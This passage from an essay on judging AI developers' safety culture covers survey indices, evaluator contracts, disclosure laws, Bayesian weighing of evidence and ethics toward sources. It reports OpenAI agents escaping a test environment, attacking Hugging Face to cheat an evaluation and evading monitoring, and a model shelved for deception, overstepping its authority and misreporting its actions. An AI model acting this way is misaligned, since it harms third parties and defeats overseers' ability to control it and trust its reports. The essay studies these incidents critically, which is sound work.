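The staff who write a system card decide which questions it covers. Outsiders can also send a developer their own questions, negotiate access to its internal records, or rely on laws that require it to report. These methods have produced some unusually candid evidence. But a developer that grants access normally keeps some control over what those outsiders publish, and the most revealing reports required by law go to officials instead of the public.

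### Questions for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine AI developers on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

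The staff applied the same search rules to every company and preferred a company's own documents to second-hand reports, but they also used investigative journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed. Seven outside experts on machine learning and AI governance then graded the evidence. Each graded only areas close to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or wide disagreement among the experts.

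Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI scored 2.28. The results table lists this as a C, which fits the scale because a C+ starts at 2.3, but one sentence of the text has it as a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls. A panel more sceptical of those concerns might well have graded differently, but the institute publishes its evidence, so critics can do their own grading.

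The overall grade is a poor measure of safety culture, whoever is on the panel. Reporting culture, the indicator closest to safety culture, is one of four in the governance area and would make up about 4% of a company's overall grade if reviewers weighted the four equally. The institute acknowledges it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on practices it can observe and document. It also says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

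### What the reporting-culture indicator can see

The indicator is meant to measure whether staff can raise safety concerns without fear and expect the company to act on them. It draws on past whistleblowing cases, restrictive contracts, leaders' remarks about dissent, outside evidence on whether staff feel safe to speak, leaks, and departures linked to safety. Much of this evidence concerns conduct, and reviewers are supposed to give the last two years twice the weight of anything older.

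The institute considers it best practice for a company to have at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The evidence sheets cite no such survey for any of the nine companies. A published result would mean little without a response rate.

Without surveys, the sheets mostly list disputes. OpenAI fired an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT, and gave sexual discrimination as the reason. A Google sales employee in Britain told a tribunal that she had lost her job for reporting a manager's sexual behaviour, and a judge dismissed her claims. Such cases may be evidence of how a company handles complaints, but they are very different from disputes over whether a model is safe to release.

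The reviewers disagreed about how to assess companies with no reported incidents. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation. The first group had the better argument, because a lack of reports is weak evidence. The indicator is flawed in a similar way, because it treats a lack of leaks as a good sign even though staff also leak less when they are frightened.

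### What the whistleblowing answers show

The institute also scored each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items, from 0 to 10. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google DeepMind 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. No other company scored above 1.0, but the institute gave 0 wherever it had no information, so a low score can mean a bad policy or an unanswered survey.

Google DeepMind scored higher than OpenAI even though it had no public whistleblowing policy. Its score relies heavily on answers it gave the Future of Life Institute in 2025 and reported as unchanged in 2026. One item is about protecting staff who go to the media after other routes have failed. In 2025 both companies ticked a box saying they broadly protect disclosures to outsiders in such cases. OpenAI added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. Google DeepMind later scored 10 on this item and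 OpenAI scored 5. OpenAI may have lost marks because outsiders could read its policy and see its limits.

Both companies also said that their confidentiality clauses could limit public disclosure, though not reports to regulators. An employee who is free to tell a regulator about a rushed test could therefore still break a contract by describing it in an interview with a sociologist.

All nine companies scored 0 for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, for example by tracking the outcomes of reports and cases of retaliation. The answers therefore describe the channels that exist on paper but can't show whether anyone trusts them.

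Some answers to other questions reveal more, especially where companies added comments. OpenAI said that outside testers had finished after the company began to use its latest model widely. Google DeepMind ticked a statement that it had described every change made to its model after the final safety tests, but then commented that there had been "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which its model card summary did not mention. These answers describe particular events and neither flatters the company, so they are more credible than a ticked box about retaliation.

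The survey also asked how far each company had put its safety framework into practice. Google DeepMind said it had done so fully, and OpenAI said the work was still in progress. Anthropic and Meta said they had done so substantially, but did not provide the list of missing parts that the form asked for. OpenAI's answer is the least impressive but could easily be the most honest, so a researcher who scored these answers would risk rewarding confidence rather than honesty.

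Other questionnaires have similar problems. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, part of a voluntary reporting scheme set up by the G7 countries, includes OpenAI's statement that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries examined GPT-4o. OpenAI refers readers to the model's system card for details, so anyone who cites both documents for this testing is using the same evidence twice.

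### Terms for outside evaluators

Evaluators such as METR, the research nonprofit that contributes to system cards, see more than researchers could learn from any questionnaire, but their contracts determine how much they can share.

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers sign non-disclosure agreements and need written approval before publishing their work. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version that the public can't yet use. The outputs of an early version that is never released could therefore stay confidential after the finished model comes out, even if the early version's faults were what worried the testers. The contract terms are confidential too, so testers might have been unable to explain these restrictions if OpenAI had not published them. OpenAI offers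 to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results.

In its answers to the Index, OpenAI said that testers may publish without approval if they run their tests on the released model. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards, as Google DeepMind does over its model cards.

A company's right to block publication can mislead readers even if every published word is true. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 40 of them. If companies quietly block 30 of those 40, the public sees 70 reports, only 10 of which (14%) describe a serious problem. If evaluators are allowed to announce that a company blocked a report, readers know that 30 reports are missing, and they can be suspicious.

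METR obtained a right of this kind for a study of Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that the team reviewed employee surveys and data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Baker Panel used a similar mix of methods at BP, on a much larger scale. A study of safety culture could use the same arrangement as METR's.

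METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out the terms on which METR could publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they have to rely on METR's judgement.

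Anthropic wrote one version of an August risk report for the public and another for METR. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". The public sentence is consistent with the estimate, but it makes a close call sound settled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

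This suggests that uncertainty can disappear between an internal document and a public one, as it seems to have done between the Fable 5 system card and the launch announcement. Outsiders who read only the public version of a risk report should assume that the private version expresses more uncertainty. This doesn't show that Anthropic's staff were deceiving themselves, since they wrote down their doubts and showed them to an outsider who was likely to notice the difference.

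Inside access also lets an evaluator criticise a company's methods. METR (2026) judged in May that an Anthropic report from February did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was an internal survey about staff's use of models, which METR thought provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, framing and loosely graded questions. Having a full list of employees evidently does not guarantee a good survey. The February report also relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to omit it.

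### Who gets studied, and by whom

METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's work and three of OpenAI's between October 2025 and November 2026, but no separate review of xAI, Meta or Google DeepMind. Anthropic may therefore have more published criticism because it gave more reviewers access, rather than because it had more problems.

METR is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, but it has reason to stay on good terms with developers because they give it model access and free computing credits, which it could lose if a company took offence. Its criticism of Anthropic suggests that this has not silenced it, though outsiders can't see what it decided not to pursue.

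An evaluator also controls access to what it learns. METR (2026) describes confidentiality rules under which only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model, which they refer to by a codename. An academic who wanted to check METR's account of a company would need the cooperation of both organisations.

Most of this work concerns models and safeguards, so it reveals culture only indirectly. In two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, outside testers found new weaknesses in the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents for misbehaviour. Weaknesses are unsurprising in new software, so a researcher interested in culture would want to know how soon each company fixed them and whether its engineers welcomed or disputed the findings.

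OpenAI invited outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Such a list is better evidence of how staff respond to criticism than a promise to welcome it, and developers could easily publish one after every outside review.

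The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but can't replace them. That is reasonable, because an assessor on a three-week visit can't review every decision. The argument is also a reason to study the internal processes, which companies have invited few evaluators to do.

### Independence by permission

Even generous access can have limits, as an example from social media research shows. In 2020 Meta let a group of outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected users during the US presidential election. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over their papers, much better terms than OpenAI offers its testers. But Meta's staff handled the raw data to protect users' privacy.

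Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent witness. In a 2023 article in *Science*, he judged the research rigorous but did not think the project should be a model for future collaborations. He called it "independence by permission". Meta had decided that the project would happen. The academics could choose their own questions, but they depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed, so they could not know which questions the company's records might have answered.

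One experiment compared Facebook's normal feed with a feed in date order. A later critique in *Science* showed that Meta had temporarily changed the normal feed around the election in ways that reduced misinformation, so the comparison may not have held for an ordinary month.

The same thing could happen in a study of safety culture if a developer gave a researcher every report in its incident database, but staff settled disputed launches in a chat channel the researcher had never heard of. The database could be complete and still contain none of the important decisions. Researchers who negotiate access should first ask for a list of the systems in which staff record decisions, and ask several employees whether anything is missing from it. They should also ask what the company changed while the researchers were there.

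### Co-authors and reporters

Outsiders sometimes write papers with a developer's staff. In September 2026, Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, a think tank, published a paper on AI that speeds up its own development. Their co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder. The next day, Chan told journalists that developers can't be fully trusted to report on their models' safety, and that companies often run models internally without key safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

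Working with company staff did not stop Chan from criticising their employers. But Chan criticised the companies' present conduct at the briefing, while the paper was about a future risk. A joint paper needs wording that every author can accept, so what the outside authors say separately may be more informative.

Reporters usually keep control of their text, but they have no right to see records, and a company can stop cooperating at any time. Karen Hao, who later wrote *Empire of AI*, spent three days at OpenAI's offices in 2019. Her profile described a company much more secretive than its public image, and OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years. In 2023 Anthropic let Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* sit in on product meetings before it launched Claude 2. Such meetings are close to what a culture researcher would most like to observe, but people who know that a reporter is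 listening may put off difficult conversations.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Laws can require information from companies that would not give researchers access. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three focus on large developers of the most capable models. The table also includes the voluntary EU code of practice.

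| Disclosure | Required by | Who sees it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | SB 53, RAISE Act, EU code | The public under the state laws; the EU's AI Office under the code | Policy |
| Report on each new model | SB 53, EU code | The public in California; the AI Office | Which tests the company says it ran |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | How staff judge models before release |
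| Serious incidents | SB 53, RAISE Act, EU code | State or EU officials | Conduct, after something has gone wrong |
| Annual independent audit, from 2028 | SB 315 | The auditor | Conduct, if the auditor examines decisions |

The disclosures that reach the public are the least revealing. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, one of the first documents produced for SB 53, is another statement of policy. It describes how the company assesses dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, protects its models' weights and responds to incidents. The summaries of risk from internal use, which developers normally send every three months, should reveal more about what staff currently believe, but California exempts them from its public records law.

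Officials in Europe can also see things that the public can't. Under the EU code, a developer's report on a model includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape how the model behaves. The Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their released models.

SB 53 still helps outsiders in two ways. A company that redacts a published document has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, much as METR could at Anthropic. The law also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they follow their frameworks. The Index has to assume that companies tell the truth, and this ban makes that assumption slightly more reasonable. Researchers should still expect careful wording, since lawyers will have checked the statements.

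From 2027, California will publish annual summaries of incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, with identifying details removed. These may show whether reports are becoming more common across the industry, though a rise could mean either more accidents or more honest reporting. They will be much less useful for studying one company.

### Securities filings

Anthropic now publishes securities filings, which the law requires so that investors can judge a company's finances and risks. American rules cover the size of the workforce, important lawsuits and contracts, and, for most listed companies, top executives' pay, among other things. The company and its executives can be liable for misleading investors, so a headcount in a filing is more dependable than one from LinkedIn.

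Filings are most useful for developers whose main business is AI. Google DeepMind is a small part of Alphabet's accounts, and xAI has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. Even Anthropic has no general duty to report how many people test its models or what it spends on them, unless the amount matters to investors.

Lawyers write the section on risks partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so a warning that a model could cause serious harm doesn't show that managers expect it to. A new warning may be informative, especially if it appears soon after an incident. Information on executive pay could be a filing's best evidence of culture. If a chief executive's bonus depended on revenue and launch dates but not on safety, that would show what the board had chosen to reward, whatever the company had promised in its safety framework.

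### Near misses and audits

Incident reports give the most direct evidence of conduct, because they describe what people did on a particular day. In a case from July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. According to Gioino, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and carried out the attack in an attempt to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test, and its own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. OpenAI paused training after a later escape.

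Outsiders can learn from this that somebody chose to run the test without safeguards, that the backup failed, and that managers were willing to stop training at some cost. The information became public partly because the victim was another company with its own reasons to speak. If the agents had broken into one of OpenAI's own servers, the public might never have found out.

SB 53 would not necessarily have required a report in that case. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. An escape that hurts nobody counts only if the model deceived its developer to get round its controls, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many near misses would not qualify. At Texas City, earlier vapour releases that did not ignite were among the best evidence of how BP's managers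 responded to warnings.

Illinois's audits could fill this gap if auditors check the records of a sample of launches against the company's framework. Reading the framework alone would only show them what the company promises. Suppose a company released 20 models in a year and skipped a required review for four of them. An auditor who picked five releases at random and checked their records would have about a 72% chance of finding at least one skipped review. If the company picked the five, it could leave out the four with skipped reviews, and the auditor would find none.

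## How should conflicting evidence be combined?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model that had done badly in safety tests. Within a week, the press had reported that the company had fired three safety researchers, and the man who led the writing of its safety reports had resigned and called its culture "broken". A researcher can combine such evidence by specifying the claim in question, estimating how strongly each piece bears on it, and checking whether any two pieces come from the same source. This is better than tallying good and bad headlines, which would mostly show how much each side talks to the press.

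### A ladder of claims

"OpenAI has a good safety culture" is too vague to test. It helps to replace it with four claims, each usually harder to establish than the one before:

1. A safety policy exists.
2. Staff follow it.
3. Staff trust it, so they expect that using it will do some good and won't cost them their jobs.
4. It changes decisions when the costs are high.

Evidence that a safety policy exists may do little to show whether staff follow or trust it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is enough to establish that the company has a policy of not deploying a model that reaches its "High" threshold for dangerous abilities until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. The company's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but a board committee oversees their decisions. A researcher would need records of actual launches to find out whether staff follow this policy, and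 a confidential survey that most of them answered to find out whether they trust it.

Supporting the fourth claim requires a case in which the company gave up a lot to follow the policy. A company that delays a minor product in a quiet month gives up very little, so the delay doesn't show what it would do with its best model when a competitor is ahead.

Companies don't have to develop a safety culture in a fixed order of stages. Leaders might stop a dangerous launch even though their staff are afraid to report problems, so each claim about a company's safety culture should be judged separately.

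### From evidence to odds

For each piece of evidence, the researcher asks how likely it would be if the culture were poor and how likely if it were sound. The first probability divided by the second is called the likelihood ratio. The odds that the culture is poor are then:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a researcher starts from even odds (1 to 1, or 50%) that a developer's safety culture is poor. The researcher judges a former employee's public complaint to be three times as likely under a poor culture as under a good one, and a fall in the share of staff who work on safety to be only 1.2 times as likely. The odds of a poor culture become 1 × 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 to 1, which is a probability of 3.6 / 4.6, or 78%.

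The same former employee then talks to a second newspaper. Someone who has already gone public will probably give a second interview whatever the culture is like, so the ratio for the second story, given the first, is close to 1. The probability stays at about 78%. Multiplying by three again would wrongly raise the odds to 10.8 to 1, or 92%. If the second story included a test log that the first did not, the log would need its own ratio.

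The ratios are judgements, so researchers should check how much the answer depends on them. If the complaint's ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6, the result would range from 64% to 88%. A reader who started from odds of 1 to 4 would end at 47%. Researchers should also publish their ratios so that readers can replace the ones they disagree with.

The ratio also depends on how the researcher describes the evidence. Imagine a company with 4,500 staff, each of whom has a 1 in 2,000 chance of complaining publicly in a given year if the culture is sound, and three times that chance if it is poor. The probability that at least one person complains is about 89% if the culture is sound and 99.9% if it is poor, so the ratio for "somebody complained" is only 1.1. At a large company, the existence of a complaint is therefore very weak evidence about the culture. The researcher can learn more from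 what the person saw, whether the details can be verified, and how many people complained independently.

### What both sides accept about OpenAI

The events of autumn 2026 followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. OpenAI does not dispute the attack, and acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models also compromised part of its own research infrastructure. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that by mid-August OpenAI had paused its most advanced training because of a later escape.

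Both sides also accept that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, that it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and that David Robinson resigned after three and a half years. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which states that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The two sides disagree about what these events mean.

| Event | Reading that favours OpenAI | Critical reading | What would help separate them |
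|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety tests stopped an important launch | The company gave up little and avoided another scandal | A bad test result when a delay would be much more expensive |
| Robinson resigns | He wants more caution than the company thinks necessary, and it is already making changes | The schedule left safety staff too little time | For each launch, the dates when tests ended and managers decided to go ahead |
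| OpenAI dismisses three researchers | They broke rules on sensitive information | They lost their jobs for working closely with outside evaluators | What the information was, and how OpenAI treated similar breaches |
| OpenAI says stricter rules are slowing releases | The policy now affects the schedule | The statement describes a policy, not how staff apply it | Records of a launch that the new rules delayed |

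### Did safety tests change a costly decision?

The shelving is the best evidence for the fourth claim on the ladder. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations covering whether it stayed within its authority and reported what it had done. This is more convincing than a general appeal to caution because other people could, in principle, repeat the tests.

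It is harder to tell how much OpenAI lost by canceling GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, so it had new products to sell. Customers also did not wait long for a replacement, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). Releasing GPT-6.1 could also have hurt OpenAI. Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, a company that cared only about its reputation might have hesitated to sell a model that exceeded its instructions.

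The August pause may have been a bigger sacrifice. OpenAI described it as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. But the pause and the shelving both followed the same embarrassing summer, so they are not fully independent signs of restraint.

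Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic* is the main evidence on the other side. He was in a good position to judge because he had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) adds that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. The fullest quotations are in *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents. Robinson wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. He also argued that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and said he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

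Robinson's remark about sprinting describes something he experienced for years, so it deserves more weight than his general verdict that the culture is broken. His remark about colleagues' experience covers only people he met, but a researcher could partly check it against OpenAI employees' career histories. He disclosed that he had hired a PR firm and said the decision to speak was his alone. The firm may help explain why the essay got so much attention, but it has no bearing on whether he is right.

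OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Both men could be right, because a company can stop a bad launch at the last moment and still rush the work that leads up to it.

To put rough numbers on the fourth claim, suppose the shelving is twice as likely if safety rules do change costly decisions at OpenAI as if they don't, and Robinson's account is 1.5 times as likely if they don't. Starting from even odds, the odds in favour of the claim are then 2 / 1.5, or 1.33 to 1, which is a probability of 57%. Someone who thinks the shelving cost OpenAI almost nothing might use 1.2 instead of 2 and get 44%, while someone who thinks it was a real sacrifice might use 4 and get 73%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what the shelving cost, and neither side has published a figure.

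### One complaint, five stories

Coverage of Robinson's resignation is a real example of the double-counting problem. Bot Mutiny took its quotations from a TechCrunch article. The News International covered the same essay, as did iHeart's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). A week later, Robinson repeated his criticism in a radio interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026). Counting all five reports as separate evidence, with a ratio of 1.5 each, would multiply the odds against OpenAI by 7.6 instead of 1.5.

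A complaint from somebody else is stronger evidence. When Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, he also criticised the company's safety culture and said it had put "shiny products" first (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). But Leike was describing a much smaller company. He and Robinson also overlapped there for about a year, so one may have influenced the other. Leike's complaint is better evidence that the problem is old than that it still existed in October 2026.

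Favourable evidence needs the same treatment. When Pusateri said that OpenAI holds back models, he presumably meant decisions such as the August pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. His statement is not a further example of restraint. The company's November statement is not one either, unless it refers to a delay that outsiders had not already counted.

### Do safety staff trust the company?

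The dismissals bear mainly on the third claim. OpenAI has added little to its claim that the three dismissed employees mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not describe them. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

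The three replied in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed the letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, quotes Balesni as saying he was told that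 he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The Associated Press reports that, according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

These accounts can both be true. OpenAI may have found real breaches of its rules in conversations that the researchers sincerely considered part of their jobs. In that case, its rules for working with evaluators were unclear to the people who used them most, which would be a finding about its culture whoever was to blame.

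The most useful missing fact is what the information was. Joshua Achiam, who left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, made this point in a comment that 爱范儿 reproduces. He does not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he wants to know what kind of information could justify such a drastic step. OpenAI's account would be much more plausible if the researchers gave METR commercial secrets unrelated to its investigation, while the researchers' account would be much more plausible if they gave it details of the incident it was investigating. It would also help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed anyone else for opening the wrong email. Privacy may limit what OpenAI can say publicly about former staff, but the company could give each of them written reasons, which they could choose to publish.

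Koch and his co-authors think OpenAI has lost the benefit of the doubt. They point out that it disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced a breach, and that it did not disclose at least one other incident for weeks. Sam Altman conceded that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked". This is a fair reason to want evidence for the company's claims, but slow disclosure does not show why OpenAI fired three people. Koch and his co-authors also support whistleblowers, so they are not neutral.

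Staff may lose trust even if OpenAI was right. Former employees wrote in the letter that the company's communications had made their old colleagues "afraid to speak". The writers no longer saw the workplace firsthand and had an interest in making this claim, but the fear is plausible because colleagues saw three people lose their jobs and did not learn exactly why.

Some evidence points the other way. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which draws on an Axios report, describes researchers who openly criticise their employers and push executives towards stronger safety measures. But the article appeared the day after the first report of the dismissals, so it mostly describes how people behaved before them. The researchers are also an elite, some of whom have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and they risk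 less by annoying an executive than a programme manager like Wang does. Overall, the dismissals are moderate evidence against trust among staff who deal with outside evaluators, and weak evidence about everyone else.

### What the November statement adds

OpenAI would probably have published a statement about its safeguards whether or not they affect its hardest decisions, so the statement barely changes how likely the fourth claim is. The statement's details are more useful because an auditor could check them. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI trains models in environments without internet access, stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

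*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, an earlier document, sets a more demanding standard. OpenAI published it on 28 September, the day the company confirmed the shelving. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. An auditor could ask for this documentation and compare its date with the start of the next stage of training. If staff wrote it after that stage began, OpenAI would not be following its own policy.

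The claim that releases are slowing is harder to check from launch dates. OpenAI released at least three models in September, and a longer gap could mean a model was late for technical reasons. Outsiders would need at least one example of a model that was otherwise ready but had to wait for a safety requirement.

### If every event can be read either way

A sceptic could object that this procedure only adds numbers to existing opinions. An admirer of OpenAI will see the shelving as proof that its tests work, and a critic will see it as proof that OpenAI built a deceptive model. The critic would also have called releasing the model reckless, and people who explain every outcome the same way learn nothing from any of them.

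The objection is right about ratios that people choose after they know what happened. People can avoid this by writing down predictions beforehand, with a probability under each view. They then can't count both an event and its absence as evidence for a claim, because if the event would make the claim more likely, its absence has to make it less likely.

For example, a researcher might test the claim that OpenAI's safety staff can work freely with outside evaluators by predicting that METR will publish another review of OpenAI by the end of June 2027, based on access at least as wide as it had for the Hugging Face investigation. Suppose the researcher thinks this has an 80% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If the researcher initially gives the claim a 50% probability, such a review would raise that to 67%, and the lack of one by the deadline would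 lower it to 25%.

Two other predictions would suit the OpenAI case:

- On the day OpenAI launches its next flagship model, it will publish results for the two kinds of test on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor.
- At the end of June 2027, OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" hacking ability will be at least as strict as it was in August 2026.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the threshold, and Constantin reported that the company was rewriting the framework. That timing makes the threshold worth watching. A rewrite could make the rules clearer or stricter, but it could also weaken them. xAI removed its thresholds in 2025 after a model had exceeded them.

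A good prediction is about something that will become public whether or not the prediction is right. "OpenAI will overrule its safety staff" is a poor one, because outsiders might never find out whether it happened. Companies can also read published predictions and arrange to pass them, for instance by publishing the two test results a prediction covers and cutting others from the same report. A researcher can guard against this by giving some predictions to a third party to keep sealed until the date they cover.

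Predictions are most useful when people who disagree make them together. An admirer and a critic of OpenAI could each write down probabilities for the same ten events and how each result would change their opinion. If their probabilities match for every event, those events can't settle their disagreement, and they should look for events on which their forecasts differ.

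## What do researchers owe their sources, the company and the public?

Researchers' first duty is to their sources, who take most of the risk in this research. An employee who loses a job because a manager recognised a quotation may never get it back, whereas a researcher who misjudges an AI developer's safety culture can publish a correction.

### Consent when talking may breach a contract

Informed consent means agreeing to take part in a study after learning its purpose, its risks and how to withdraw. In a study of an AI developer, the main risks to participants are legal and financial. An engineer may break a confidentiality agreement by answering an ordinary question about a launch, and the interviewer usually hasn't seen the agreement.

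Asking sources whether they have signed a confidentiality agreement can prompt them to breach it. OpenAI's old exit agreement was itself secret, so a former employee could have broken it just by answering yes. It is safer to give every source the same warning, without asking for an answer, that contracts may forbid conversations like this one and that only the source's own lawyer can advise on them.

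Researchers also shouldn't press a source who has good reason to stop talking. Transformer reports that Sarah Wynn-Williams, who wrote the memoir about Facebook, sealed her lips and gestured to her fellow speaker whenever the conversation drifted towards the company at a London event in late 2025. An interviewer who coaxed her into saying more would get better material but might expose her to a $50,000 fine.

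Sources can consent in stages. They first agree to talk, then confirm at the end of the interview, when they know what they have said, and again when they see the quotations. The researcher should tell them in advance the last date on which they can withdraw. A signed consent form can endanger a source if it is the only record that names them. American research rules then let an ethics board waive the signature, provided the main risk to the source is a breach of confidentiality.

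### Why removing names is not enough

If a team has three members, a quotation from "a researcher on the team" gives a manager a one-in-three chance of guessing the speaker, and puts two other people under suspicion. In larger teams, a few details can also be enough to identify someone. Suppose a biology team has 24 people who test models for biological risks, a third of them are women, and one in eight joined in 2024. If sex and joining date are unrelated, "a woman who joined the biology team in 2024" describes one person.

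Researchers could adopt the Baker Panel's minimum group size of 15 when they describe a speaker, counting only the people who could have known the fact being reported. If only four people attended a meeting, attributing a quotation about it to "an employee" of a company with 4,000 staff still leaves only four possible speakers.

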